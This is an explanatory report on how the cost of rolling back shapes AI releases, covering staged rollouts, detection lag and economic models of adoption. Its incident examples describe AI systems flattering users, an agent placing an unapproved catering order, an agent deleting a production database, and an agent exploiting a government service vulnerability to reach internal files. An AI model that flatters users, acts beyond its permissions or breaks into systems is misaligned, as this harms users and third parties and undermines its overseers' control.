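# Reversibility in AI deployment: how the cost of going back shapes how a system is released

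## What does it mean to take back the release of an AI system?

Reversibility in AI deployment is how easily an organisation can return to where it stood before a release. Deployment means putting a system to real use, inside a company or with the public. Anyone who deploys an AI system has to judge the harm a wrong answer or action would do and the effort of going back if the release turns out badly. Either can be small when the other is very large.

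The release of a chatbot is fairly easy to take back. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, without users having to do anything.

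Suppose a shop's AI agent, a system that can act through tools, emails a customer to promise a refund the shop does not owe. The shop can change the agent's model overnight, much as OpenAI did, but the customer will still have the email.

In 2026, a startup co-founder asked Dot, an agent from OpenAI, to arrange an office move, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), which retells a Business Insider story. Within a few days, Dot had sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers, and had told some of them needless details about the others. The movers complained that they could not keep up with the questions. The founder looked for new movers without Dot and now rereads AI drafts before sending them. Rereading helps with future emails but does not undo the roughly 300 already sent.

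### Four things to take back

Someone who wants to take back a release may want to withdraw a model version, revoke access to a model, undo an action that an agent has taken, or recall published weights. Different people have the power to do each of these.

Whoever runs the servers can restore an earlier model version, as long as that version still exists and still works with the systems around it. Only OpenAI could do this for ChatGPT, so a single decision covered a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A business that rents a model over the internet can return only to versions that its supplier still offers. Restoring an earlier version does not withdraw the answers already given or undo what people did because of them. Those answers can include deeply personal advice, which OpenAI acknowledged people had begun to seek from ChatGPT.

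Access covers both the people who may use a model and the tools an agent may use. The provider, or an administrator at the organisation that uses the system, can withdraw either. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* describes a Manchester student's project in which a team of seven agents organised a networking event. One agent lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. Removing email access prevents further messages, but it doesn't cancel the order, which has to be settled with the caterer.

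Undoing an action often requires help from someone outside the organisation, such as the recipient of a message, a bank or the operator of a database. If nobody can erase the action, the organisation may have to offset it with a second one, called a compensating action, such as a refund after a charge. Repairs can also remain incomplete. The Indian Express article *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The company restored a partial backup, but significant gaps remained when the article was published.

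Nobody can recall open weights, which are a model's numerical parameters, published for anyone to copy and run. Even if the developer deletes its own copy, the others keep working. After the GPT-4o episode, a commentator at the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled the model back if it had been open source.

### Rolling out, rolling back and fixing forward

Rollback means returning to the earlier version, access level or permission after a release. How much must be undone depends heavily on how the system was released. In a big-bang launch, all users receive the new system at once, or an agent receives all its powers at once. A staged release expands in steps, each of which depends on the results of the last. Software engineers often begin with canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an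 evaluation that helps decide whether to continue the rollout.

Starting small limits exposure, the share of users, requests or actions that the new system handles. In an example from Google, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Giving it 5% of traffic instead of all of it lowers the failure rate for the whole service from 20% to 1%. The errors then barely show up in the overall figures, so engineers have to look at the new version's results separately.

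Software teams usually control who gets a new function with a feature flag, a switch that turns the function on or off for chosen users without anyone installing new software. The same flag can therefore widen a release or withdraw it. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a team that switches a new algorithm on for a random 1% of users while the rest stay on the old one. Flags can also restrict a function to staff, testers or paying customers, and some systems keep a few permanently as "kill switches" for operators under pressure.

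A developer can't take back a harmful release until somebody notices that something is wrong. Detection lag is the time between when a harm occurs and when someone able to stop the release recognizes it. For the GPT-4o update, it was two to three days, by which time the new version had reached everyone. OpenAI had staged the release by first trying the update on a small number of users, but that test measured whether people liked the model, and they did. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

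Lags can be much longer when an agent's work involves someone else's system. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was looking for public data on medicine spending in Australia. When it couldn't get the data by the normal route, it found a vulnerability in a government statistics service and exploited it to reach internal files, though no individual patient records. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives both July and mid-August as the date OpenAI found out, so the company's own lag was up to two and a half months. OpenAI told the Australian agency, which could fix the vulnerability, on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the agent had exploited it.

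The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs this kind of monitoring. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that introduces an externally visible change, and by that definition Google at times had up to 70 launches a week. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch.

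A team that finds a fault can fix forward instead of rolling back, which means repairing the new version while it stays live. OpenAI did both. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, and on Monday it started the rollback. The prompt change may have looked like a cure at the time. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes the OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the original system message had had unintended effects and that the team had "found an antidote". A few days later OpenAI attributed the problem largely to training. It gave an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One was a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down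 ratings.

Fixing forward works only as well as the diagnosis behind it, whereas a rollback needs no diagnosis, just an old version that was good enough. Google's engineers point out that teams with no way to roll back must find the defect, patch it and deploy the patch during the outage, which will almost certainly prolong the harm. Still, OpenAI's prompt change was probably worth having as a stopgap, since it went out before the old model came back.

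### The three parts of the cost

The cost of a bad release is the sum of three parts:

*cost of a bad release = (cost of a bad output × number of bad outputs before the stop) + rollback cost + harm that remains*

The harm from a bad output is the damage that one wrong answer or action does before anyone corrects it. The number of bad outputs is the number of requests per day multiplied by the exposure, the error rate and the number of days until the stop. Those days include the detection lag and the time the switch takes, which was about a day for GPT-4o.

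Rollback cost is the time and money it takes to go back, the dependencies that break, and the trust that users lose when the product changes. Harm that continues after the release is stopped, because switching back does not undo it, is counted separately from harm before the stop so that the same damage is not counted twice.

An example with invented figures shows why one part cannot stand in for the others. A company receives 2,000 customer emails a day and lets an agent answer 10% of them. One answer in 50 is wrong, so the agent sends four wrong emails a day, or 20 in the five days before staff notice. At £10 each in staff time and annoyance, the harm before the stop is £200. A feature flag returns the work to staff within minutes, at a cost of perhaps £50. But suppose one of the 20 emails told a customer what discount a rival customer gets, and the company has to concede £30,000 in the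 next negotiation as a result. The company could not have predicted that loss from the low error count or from how easily it switched the agent off.

Suppose instead that no email gave anything away, but that the company had dismissed the contractor who used to answer its mail. The harm before the stop is still £200, and no harm remains afterwards. Going back now requires a new contract and weeks of training, so this time the £30,000 is a rollback cost. Someone who looked only at the 20 wrong emails would rate all these releases the same. A company pays for its own rollback, but part of the harm that remains after a stop may fall on outsiders who never chose to use the system, such as the movers who had to deal with Dot's questions.

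### Keeping decisions correctable

This worry is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, called it the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". His example was the car, which designers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee how it would affect the air. By the time everyone could see the effects decades later, too much depended on the car as it was.

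Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. Croy (1996) quotes his test in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. A decision passes if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can eliminate quickly and at little expense. This test is close to the three-part cost above, which has detection lag where Collingridge has quick discovery.

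Collingridge also had a counterpart to rollback cost. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He expected trouble from technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure.

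Croy found a weakness in the advice. Correctability requires paying for monitoring and the means of repair, and early in a technology's life nobody can estimate how much of it is worth buying. The mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, and when a problem is urgent, a less flexible route can be the reasonable choice. Croy proposed, more modestly, that developers keep some correctable options among those they pursue and rely on prediction to the degree that experience supports it.

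The objection is weaker for an organisation that releases often. Google's engineers recommend basing the terms of a canary release on the record of past ones rather than on hypothetical worst cases, and a company that updates a chatbot every few weeks builds that record. A company that gives an agent control of payments for the first time has no such record, so Croy's objection still applies.

Business readers more often meet this idea as the distinction between one-way and two-way doors, which Jeff Bezos drew in Amazon's 2015 letter to shareholders. One-way doors are decisions that are irreversible or nearly so, and Bezos argued that they call for slow, careful deliberation. Two-way doors are reversible decisions, which he thought individuals or small groups with good judgement should make quickly. He was mainly worried about large companies that use the slow process for every decision and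 stop experimenting. In a footnote, he added that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large, though he acknowledged some survivorship bias.

Jeff Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, later gave a stricter definition of a two-way door in another Amazon letter. People must be able to return to where they were, and a wrong decision must have "few (if any) ramifications". By that standard, a kill switch does not make releasing an email agent a two-way door.

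For software in general, Kennelly (2024), in *Performance Tip of the Week #87*, a note for Google engineers, starts from a strong presumption that decisions are easy to reverse. Fine-grained feature flags are the clearest case. He also sets out what tends to be harder:

- **Interfaces that other programs call.** Once many teams have built on one, its owner can no longer withdraw it with a single central decision. Kennelly suggests limiting early use to a manageable set of users.
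- **Open-source libraries.** Inside a company, engineers can talk to every user and update each one. After publication, promises of compatibility make large changes difficult.
- **Stored data.** Two servers can stop using a new format for messages that they exchange and immediately decode. Once a program has saved data in that format, someone must be able to read it for as long as it is useful, which may be forever.

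Kennelly says the possibility of a bug does not make a door one-way, though he still wants tests, gradual rollouts and monitoring for every change. Stored data is the item on the list that an AI team could most easily overlook. If a new assistant has spent a month writing customer records that the old one cannot read, the team may be able to restore the old model within an hour but not use it until someone converts the records. Fixing the new assistant may then take less work than going back.

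## How should the cost of going back change the decision to release?

A choice that people can still change is worth more than its expected value shows if useful information will arrive later. Economists first showed this for decisions about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or wait. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

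*Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) sets out the argument in general form as a small decision tree. In an example with invented figures, building on the land brings in 10 this year and 40 next year, and can't be undone. Leaving the land alone brings in nothing this year, but next year the untouched land will be worth either 80 or 10, with equal chances. Someone who has to decide for both years today compares 50 from building with an average of 45 from preserving, and builds.

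Now suppose the value of the land becomes clear before next year's decision. Someone who has waited will keep the land if it is worth 80 and otherwise build, which is worth 40, for an average of 60. Waiting is now better than building right away, although none of the underlying values has changed.

The value of preserving the land for now has risen from 45 to 60, and economists call the extra 15 its option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* would count only 10, because it compares waiting with the best choice someone could commit to today, which here is building. By either measure, waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more before taking it.

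The effect does not depend on risk aversion. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is never negative, even for someone who cares only about average outcomes, because a person who chooses after learning more can still make the choice they would have made before. The paper also shows that option value matches the value of postponing an investment in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of corporate investment, which this report later applies to companies that reorganise around AI.

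In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) applies the idea to AI systems themselves and argues that a system built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. This is true of a system that treats each action as a one-off. But the 60 in the example is also an expected value. The mistake was to leave next year's decision out of the calculation, which a system that plans ahead need not do.

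Waiting can also do harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows irreversible warming. A company has a similar problem when it holds back a safer model while a flawed one stays in use.

### Learning by releasing

In the land example, the information arrives whether or not anybody builds. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thought this was wrong for AI. He assumes instead that people find out about a system's harms by using it. His paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), responded to calls for delay, including the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

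His model has two stages. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses how widely to release the system in each. The planner's choice depends on five quantities:

- *x* is the exposure in the first stage, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone).
- *b* is the benefit per stage if everyone uses the system.
- *d* is the damage per stage if everyone uses it and it turns out to be harmful. Since *d* is larger than *b*, nobody would choose to start using a system they knew to be harmful.
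- *µ* is the probability that the system is harmful.
- *δ* is the discount factor, which sets how much the second stage counts compared with the first.

If the system is harmful, releasing it to a fraction *x* of users reveals the harm with probability *x*, so a release to everyone is certain to reveal it. A first stage that reveals no harm is mildly reassuring because it lowers the probability that the system is harmful from *µ* to *µ*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *µx*). With *µ* = 0.25 and half of users exposed, the planner's estimate falls from 25% to about 14%.

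Suppose first that rollback is free. The planner withdraws the system if harm shows and otherwise releases it to everyone in the second stage. The expected value of this plan is

*V* = *x*(*b* − *µd*) + *δ*[(1 − *µx*)*b* − *µ*(1 − *x*)*d*]

The first term is the average result of the first stage. The square brackets cover the second stage. The system is still running then with probability 1 − *µx*, in which case it earns *b*. With probability *µ*(1 − *x*), it is harmful and nobody has noticed, so it also does damage *d*.

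This expression is linear in *x*, so no intermediate exposure can do better than both releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody. If a trial is so small that the planner would stop even after a quiet first stage, the planner learns nothing useful from it, and the choice is still between everyone and nobody. Releasing to everyone gives *b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*, which is positive when *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*).

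With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, that threshold is about 0.39. Without any learning, the planner would release only below 0.25, where the average benefit equals the average damage. Between these thresholds, the planner expects a loss in the first stage but releases anyway to learn whether the system is harmful. At *µ* = 0.35, the first stage loses 0.4 on average. But there is a 65% chance that the system is harmless and the second stage adds 0.9, which makes the average gain from the second stage 0.585.

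When rollback is impossible, everyone who received the system in the first stage keeps it, even after the harm has come to light. The planner has to subtract *δµ*(*d* − *b*)*x*² from the value above. The expression now has a peak, at

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *µd*)/(2*δµ*(*d* − *b*))

With the same numbers, releasing to everyone is best only up to a *µ* of about 0.15. The best first stage is 69% of users at *µ* = 0.20, 50% at *µ* = 0.25, and about 41% at *µ* = 0.286. Beyond that point it drops straight to zero, because the planner does better not to release at all. At *µ* = 0.35, for example, the planner should not release to anyone, even though free rollback would justify a release to everyone.

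These results follow from Gans's own expressions for expected value, but the formulas in his January 2024 draft are different. The draft's reversible threshold has *d* − *δb* where it should have *d* + *δb*, and the draft's version would allow a full release up to *µ* = 0.61. Its formula for the best partial release would give 94% instead of 69% at *µ* = 0.20. Its upper cut-off for an irreversible release, about 0.33, leaves out the comparison with not releasing.

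The errors do not overturn Gans's main argument. In the version published under the same title in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and that the case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is potentially reversible.

### When going back has a price

Most releases lie somewhere between free rollback and none, and Gans works out only the two extremes. The extension to the cases in between is this report's own. Suppose that withdrawing a full release costs *c*, and that withdrawing a partial one costs proportionally less. Once harm comes to light, the planner pays *cx* to go back, provided that this is cheaper than living with the net loss of (*d* − *b*)*x*. The best first stage is then

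*x* = [*b* − *µd* + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)]/(2*δµc*)

or everyone, if the formula gives more than 1. As before, the planner also has to check that releasing beats not releasing. At *µ* = 0.25 the formula reduces to 1.5/*c*. The table gives the best first stage for the same *b*, *d* and *δ*.

| Probability of harm (*µ*) | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
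| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the same as Gans's irreversible case. Above *c* = 3, going back costs more than putting up with the damage, so nobody goes back even if they technically could.

In this model, partial release is worthwhile only because going back is costly. This is surprising, since people usually think companies stage releases because they can go back. The expected cost of rollback depends on *x*² because halving the first stage halves both the chance of discovering a harm that forces a withdrawal and the amount to withdraw. That cost therefore falls to a quarter, while the expected result of the first stage and the chance of learning fall only by half. If rollback is free, a smaller first stage saves nothing on rollback, so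 if a first stage is worthwhile at all, it should include everyone.

Engineers still stage releases that they can reverse within minutes, and with good reason. A small sample often reveals nearly as much as the whole population, which Gans's model leaves out. Suppose a trial on 5% of users would expose the harm as surely as a full release. At *µ* = 0.35, with free rollback, the trial is worth about 0.57 and a full release 0.19. Below *µ* = 0.25, a full release is still worth more, because each additional user brings more expected benefit than expected harm. How large each successive stage should be depends on how quickly the evidence builds up, which the next section covers.

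The table also shows that a wrong estimate of the rollback cost can reverse the decision. At *µ* = 0.30, a team that expects a rollback cost of 1 should release to everyone, whereas a team that expects a cost of 2 should not release at all. The best first stage drops from 59% to zero at a cost of about 1.9. A team could estimate the danger correctly and still make the wrong decision because it forgot, for example, that the old system cannot read the new system's records.

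The same calculation gives the value of lowering the cost of rollback. At *µ* = 0.25, the best plan is worth 0.68 when rollback costs nothing, 0.45 at *c* = 1, 0.25 at *c* = 2 and 0.17 at *c* = 3. Cutting the cost from 3 to 1 is worth 0.28, more than a quarter of the value a full release produces in one stage. Only someone who can estimate *µ* and *d* can use this calculation to answer Croy's question of how much correctability to build in.

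Environmental economists have already made this extension, and their results are a reason not to treat the irreversibility effect as a general rule. Mäler considers land that people can restore at a fixed cost per unit. He finds that the prospect of better information may justify a smaller or larger first step, depending on the case. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some results about option value need changing when development can be partial instead of all or nothing.

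### If time does the teaching

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reach a more cautious conclusion than Gans in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", after which it does damage wherever it is used. Each sector that has switched then has some probability, *η*, of being unable to switch back.

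People in this economy learn by waiting. The longer they go without a disaster, the less likely it becomes that one is coming, no matter how many sectors have switched. A sector should switch once its immediate gain is larger than

*µ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck with the new technology)

where *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one. As *µ* falls, the sectors with the least potential damage switch first and the more dangerous ones follow. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

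In the worked case, a disaster has a prior probability of 20% and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Slower adoption is better for the faster-growing technology because the damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay loses little relative to a large and distant benefit. If no disaster has occurred by year 40, its probability has fallen from 20% to about 3%.

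The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. They depend on assumed values, including a disaster probability that Acemoglu and Lensman set at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. In the journal version, which has the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) call the adoption path only "typically" convex, meaning that adoption usually accelerates, and say that faster growth slows adoption if the damage is large.

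The probability that a sector cannot switch back, *η*, multiplies the entire expected loss. If every sector could always switch back, that loss would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. So Acemoglu and Lensman agree with Gans that easy reversal weakens the case for going slowly. They disagree with him about whether people can learn about the harm without releasing the system.

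Gans calls learning that does not depend on adoption "lab learning". He compares lab learning, and learning that does depend on adoption, with a case where nobody learns, to see whether the prospect of learning makes first-stage adoption more or less attractive. In his table, an optimist is a planner who expects the benefit to exceed the damage, which in the worked example means *µ* below 0.25.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
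|---|---|---|
| By using the system | Learning speeds adoption up | Learning delays an optimist and speeds up a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, or with time | No effect | Learning delays an optimist and has no effect on a pessimist |

In the worked example, an optimist with free rollback already releases to everyone, so learning by use makes the release more valuable but no wider. A pessimist with an irreversible release speeds up only when *µ* is between 0.25 and about 0.29. That range is narrow, though Gans lists this as one of four cases in which learning by use matters.

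The best plan changes when a laboratory can detect the harm. Suppose the release is irreversible and the laboratory has a 50% chance of catching the harm during the first stage. If *µ* is below about 0.19, the planner should release to everyone at once. If *µ* is between about 0.19 and 0.40, the planner should wait one stage, then release to everyone if the laboratory finds nothing. At *µ* = 0.20, for example, a planner with this laboratory should start with no users, rather than the 69% that would be best if the planner could learn only from use.

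Neither paper settles which assumption fits AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say that they modelled learning as independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption may in practice help people learn or add to the risk. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, and gives drugs and building codes as examples. Tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to the system.

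Whether a company can find a harm before release probably depends more on the harm than on the technology. A company can test whether an agent deletes databases by giving it a dummy one, but it can't find out in the same way whether pupils who use a chatbot for five years learn less. GPT-4o's sycophancy falls between these cases, because it became obvious in live use but better laboratory tests might well have caught it. A harm that a company first sees in public may therefore have been detectable before release.

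Acemoglu and Lensman also stage adoption differently from Gans. He models a growing share of users receiving one system, while they have each sector switch completely, with some sectors risking more damage than others. For an AI company, their approach is closer to permitting low-risk uses first than to starting with 1% of users.

### Outsiders, late harm and rivals

Gans's planner counts everyone's losses, but a company has less reason to count losses that fall on others. Suppose the company in the worked example keeps all of the benefit but bears only half of the damage, so *d* is 2 for the company and 4 for society. If the release is irreversible and *µ* = 0.25, the company would release to everyone, although releasing to 50% would be best for society. That would reduce the expected social gain from 0.17 to zero. Something similar happens when customers bear part of the rollback cost.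 If that cost is 1 for the company and 2 for society, the company again releases to everyone, although 75% would be better for society.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion for whole sectors. Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt too early, and the most dangerous uses may come before some safer ones, since spreading disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform. The tax that would correct this is higher where users are more likely to be unable to go back. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) likewise concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to limit AI's risks as much as society would want.

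Gans's case for releasing in order to learn is weaker when harm appears late. If a harmful system shows its fault during the first stage only half as often as he assumes, releasing to everyone is right only up to a *µ* of about 0.30, down from 0.39, even with free rollback. Seeing no harm after a release to half of users is also weaker evidence of safety, lowering the probability of harm from 25% to 20% instead of 14%. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian statistics service, a few weeks without bad news would have been poor evidence that the agent was safe.

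In the model, late harm oddly makes the best first stage of an irreversible release larger. At *µ* = 0.20 it rises from 69% to 87%, because the planner learns less by holding users back and so gains less from doing it. This result comes from having only two stages. A real company that expects slow-moving harm could extend the first stage until the evidence comes in, which the model does not allow, so it would be unwise to use the 87% to argue for a wider launch.

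Gans also assumes that damage grows in proportion to exposure, which is not always true. If one leaked trade secret does the same harm whether 5% or 100% of customers use the agent, a small first stage carries most of the risk and brings little of the benefit. With *µ* = 0.25 and damage fixed at 4, releasing to half of users has an expected benefit of 0.5 and an expected damage of 1, an expected net loss of 0.5, while a full release would break even. In such a case, restricting what the agent can reach is useful, but limiting the number of users does little good.

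Other harms grow faster than exposure. Gans mentions that a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broader effects on behaviour once it is widely used. A trial on a few users that finds no problems is weak evidence against that kind of harm, however long it runs. Gans also sets aside catastrophic risks to focus on familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyber-attacks, so his thresholds should not be used for a release that might cause a catastrophe.

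Competition can remove the advantage of holding back. In the worked example, users who miss the first stage can still join in the second. If they instead leave for a competitor permanently, the size of the first stage determines the size of the second. A company that cannot roll back then has no way to act on what it learns, so it releases to everyone whenever *µ* is below 0.25. At *µ* = 0.20, such a company would launch to everyone at once instead of starting with a 69% first stage, even if it bears all of the damage itself.

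Competition also affects how hard companies look for harm before a launch. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, point out that the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman don't let firms or regulators choose how much to investigate. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, so investigating more lowers its chance of developing the product successfully. Firms competing for the whole market in this model each investigate less than a monopolist would.

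Total investigation may still go up, because several firms are looking and one discovery is enough. This tends to happen when luck largely determines which firm wins, since each firm then worries less about losing its place. When the winner is more predictable, competition reduces investigation and leaves more of it to regulators. Figueroa and colleagues consider products that nobody can easily modify once the harm is known, so their results apply more directly to published model weights than to a chatbot that its owner can replace quickly.

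Their model also suggests that penalties can make companies less willing to investigate whether their products cause harm. If a regulator permits a product whose harm is unknown but fines the company once the harm is proven, the company gains nothing by investigating and risks a fine. In a staged release, the company would then have less reason to monitor its first users closely, although monitoring them is the purpose of starting with a few.

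Gans's recommendations are more cautious than the phrase "faster adoption" suggests. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and for finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. The second proposal matters more in the worked example. At *µ* = 0.30, no first stage of any size is worthwhile if going back costs 2, but if it costs 1, releasing to everyone is the right choice.

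## What does a staged release save compared with a launch to everyone at once?

A staged release usually starts with shadow testing, in which the team runs the new system beside the old one on the same requests, sends users only the old system's answers, and compares the two. Users aren't exposed to the new system's bad outputs, but the team can't see how they would react to its answers. An agent tested this way also needs simulated tools, because with real ones it would duplicate the old system's actions, such as sending an email.

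Next, the team gives the new system to a small, random share of users. Staff and volunteers are a poor substitute because they may ask for different things than other users. Google's engineers call the part of the service that gets the change the "canary" and the rest the "control", and they treat the comparison as an A/B test, in which users are assigned to versions at random. Google's automated checker, described in *Canary Analysis* (2018), tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. A network failure that hits both groups therefore doesn't count against the new version, but the check also misses any fault that both versions share.

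The team should decide before the stage starts which results will stop it. Suppose the old system gets 2% of requests wrong, and the new one will handle 1,000 requests in its first stage. If the team stops at more than 30 errors, it will wrongly stop an equally good version about 1% of the time and fail to stop a version with twice the error rate about 6% of the time. With only 100 requests and a limit of three errors, those figures rise to 14% and 43%. Google judges a canary process by both kinds of mistake, and also wants the evaluation built into the release process so that a bad result holds the release back.

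If the results stay within the limits, the team widens the release and repeats the check with more users. Otherwise it rolls back.

### Bad outputs before the stop

How much harm this prevents depends mainly on how long the team takes to notice a fault and go back:

*bad outputs before the stop = cases needed for recognition + daily bad outputs at full exposure × share exposed × (detection lag + rollback time)*

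The cases needed for recognition are the bad outputs that must occur before anyone could tell something is wrong. One deleted database may be enough, but a slight bias in an assistant's advice might take hundreds of conversations to show. The lag starts with the last of these cases.

Suppose a faulty version would produce 100 bad outputs a day if released to everyone. One bad output is enough to reveal the fault, but it takes two days to detect and rollback takes another day. A launch to everyone would then produce 1 + 100 × (2 + 1) = 301 bad outputs, while a stage with 1% of users would produce 1 + 1 × (2 + 1) = 4.

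If detection lag and rollback time were both zero, each launch would produce exactly one bad output, and staging would save nothing. It would only delay that output, from an average of about a quarter of an hour after launch to about a day. A team that can detect and reverse a fault within minutes gets most of the benefit of staging even if it launches to everyone at once.

Small stages are slow to reveal faults that are hard to recognise. If the team needs 20 cases to recognise a fault, a full launch produces them in about five hours and a 1% stage in about 20 days. The 1% stage still does far less harm, with 23 bad outputs instead of 320, but a team that widens the release after a week will probably do so before it has seen enough cases.

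### What the delay costs

While a good version is in its first stage, most users go without it. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, point out that this loss adds up quickly at companies that release thousands of features a year.

Suppose the version in the example has a 10% chance of being bad, each bad output costs $500, and the team plans a 1% stage of five days. The stage prevents 297 bad outputs if the team catches the fault before widening the release. With a two-day lag, that requires the first bad output to occur within three days, and there is a 5% chance that it won't. Allowing for late discoveries, staging a bad version prevents about 288 bad outputs on average, which saves about $144,000. Since the version has only a 10% chance of being bad, the expected saving is about $14,400.

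But there is a 90% chance that the version is good, in which case staging makes 99% of users wait five days unnecessarily. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.99 × 5, or about 4.5 days of the release's full value. Staging therefore saves money on average as long as a good release is worth less than about $3,200 a day.

This calculation assumes that bad outputs occur at random and in proportion to exposure, that they are equally harmful, and that the old system does not produce them. It also assumes that a bad version brings no benefit, that users who wait never recover the benefit they miss in the meantime, that running the stage costs nothing, and that rollback takes a day but is otherwise free. The table shows how the threshold changes when one part of the example is changed.

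| Change to the example | Staging pays if a good release is worth less than |
|---|---|
| None | $3,200 a day |
| The chance of a bad version is 1% | $290 a day |
| Lag and rollback together take one hour | $46 a day |
| Rollback costs $100,000 after a full launch, and proportionally less after a stage | $5,300 a day |
| The stage covers 5% of users for 2.6 days | $6,300 a day |

A costly rollback strengthens the case for staging, as it did in the extension of Gans's model, but a bigger, shorter first stage strengthens it most. Exposing 5% of users allows 16 bad outputs before the stop instead of four, but the first one appears five times as fast, so the team can finish in about half the time with the same 5% risk of a late discovery. A very small stage can be less cautious than a larger one, because it can slow the release so much that the team skips staging. The two-day lag, which already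 takes up most of the 2.6 days, remains whatever the stage size.

### How much a clean stage proves

The 5% chance of a late discovery comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If a system makes an error with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a system with a higher error rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely a fault was before the trials.

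After 100 trials without an error, the error rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 error-free trials.

Suppose the system in the example handles 100,000 requests a day, so that 100 bad outputs a day means one in 1,000 requests. A 1% stage handles 1,000 requests a day, or 5,000 in five days. Because of the two-day lag, nobody would yet have recognised a bad output from the last 2,000. The team can therefore count only the first 3,000 as clean, which is just enough to put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the error rate.

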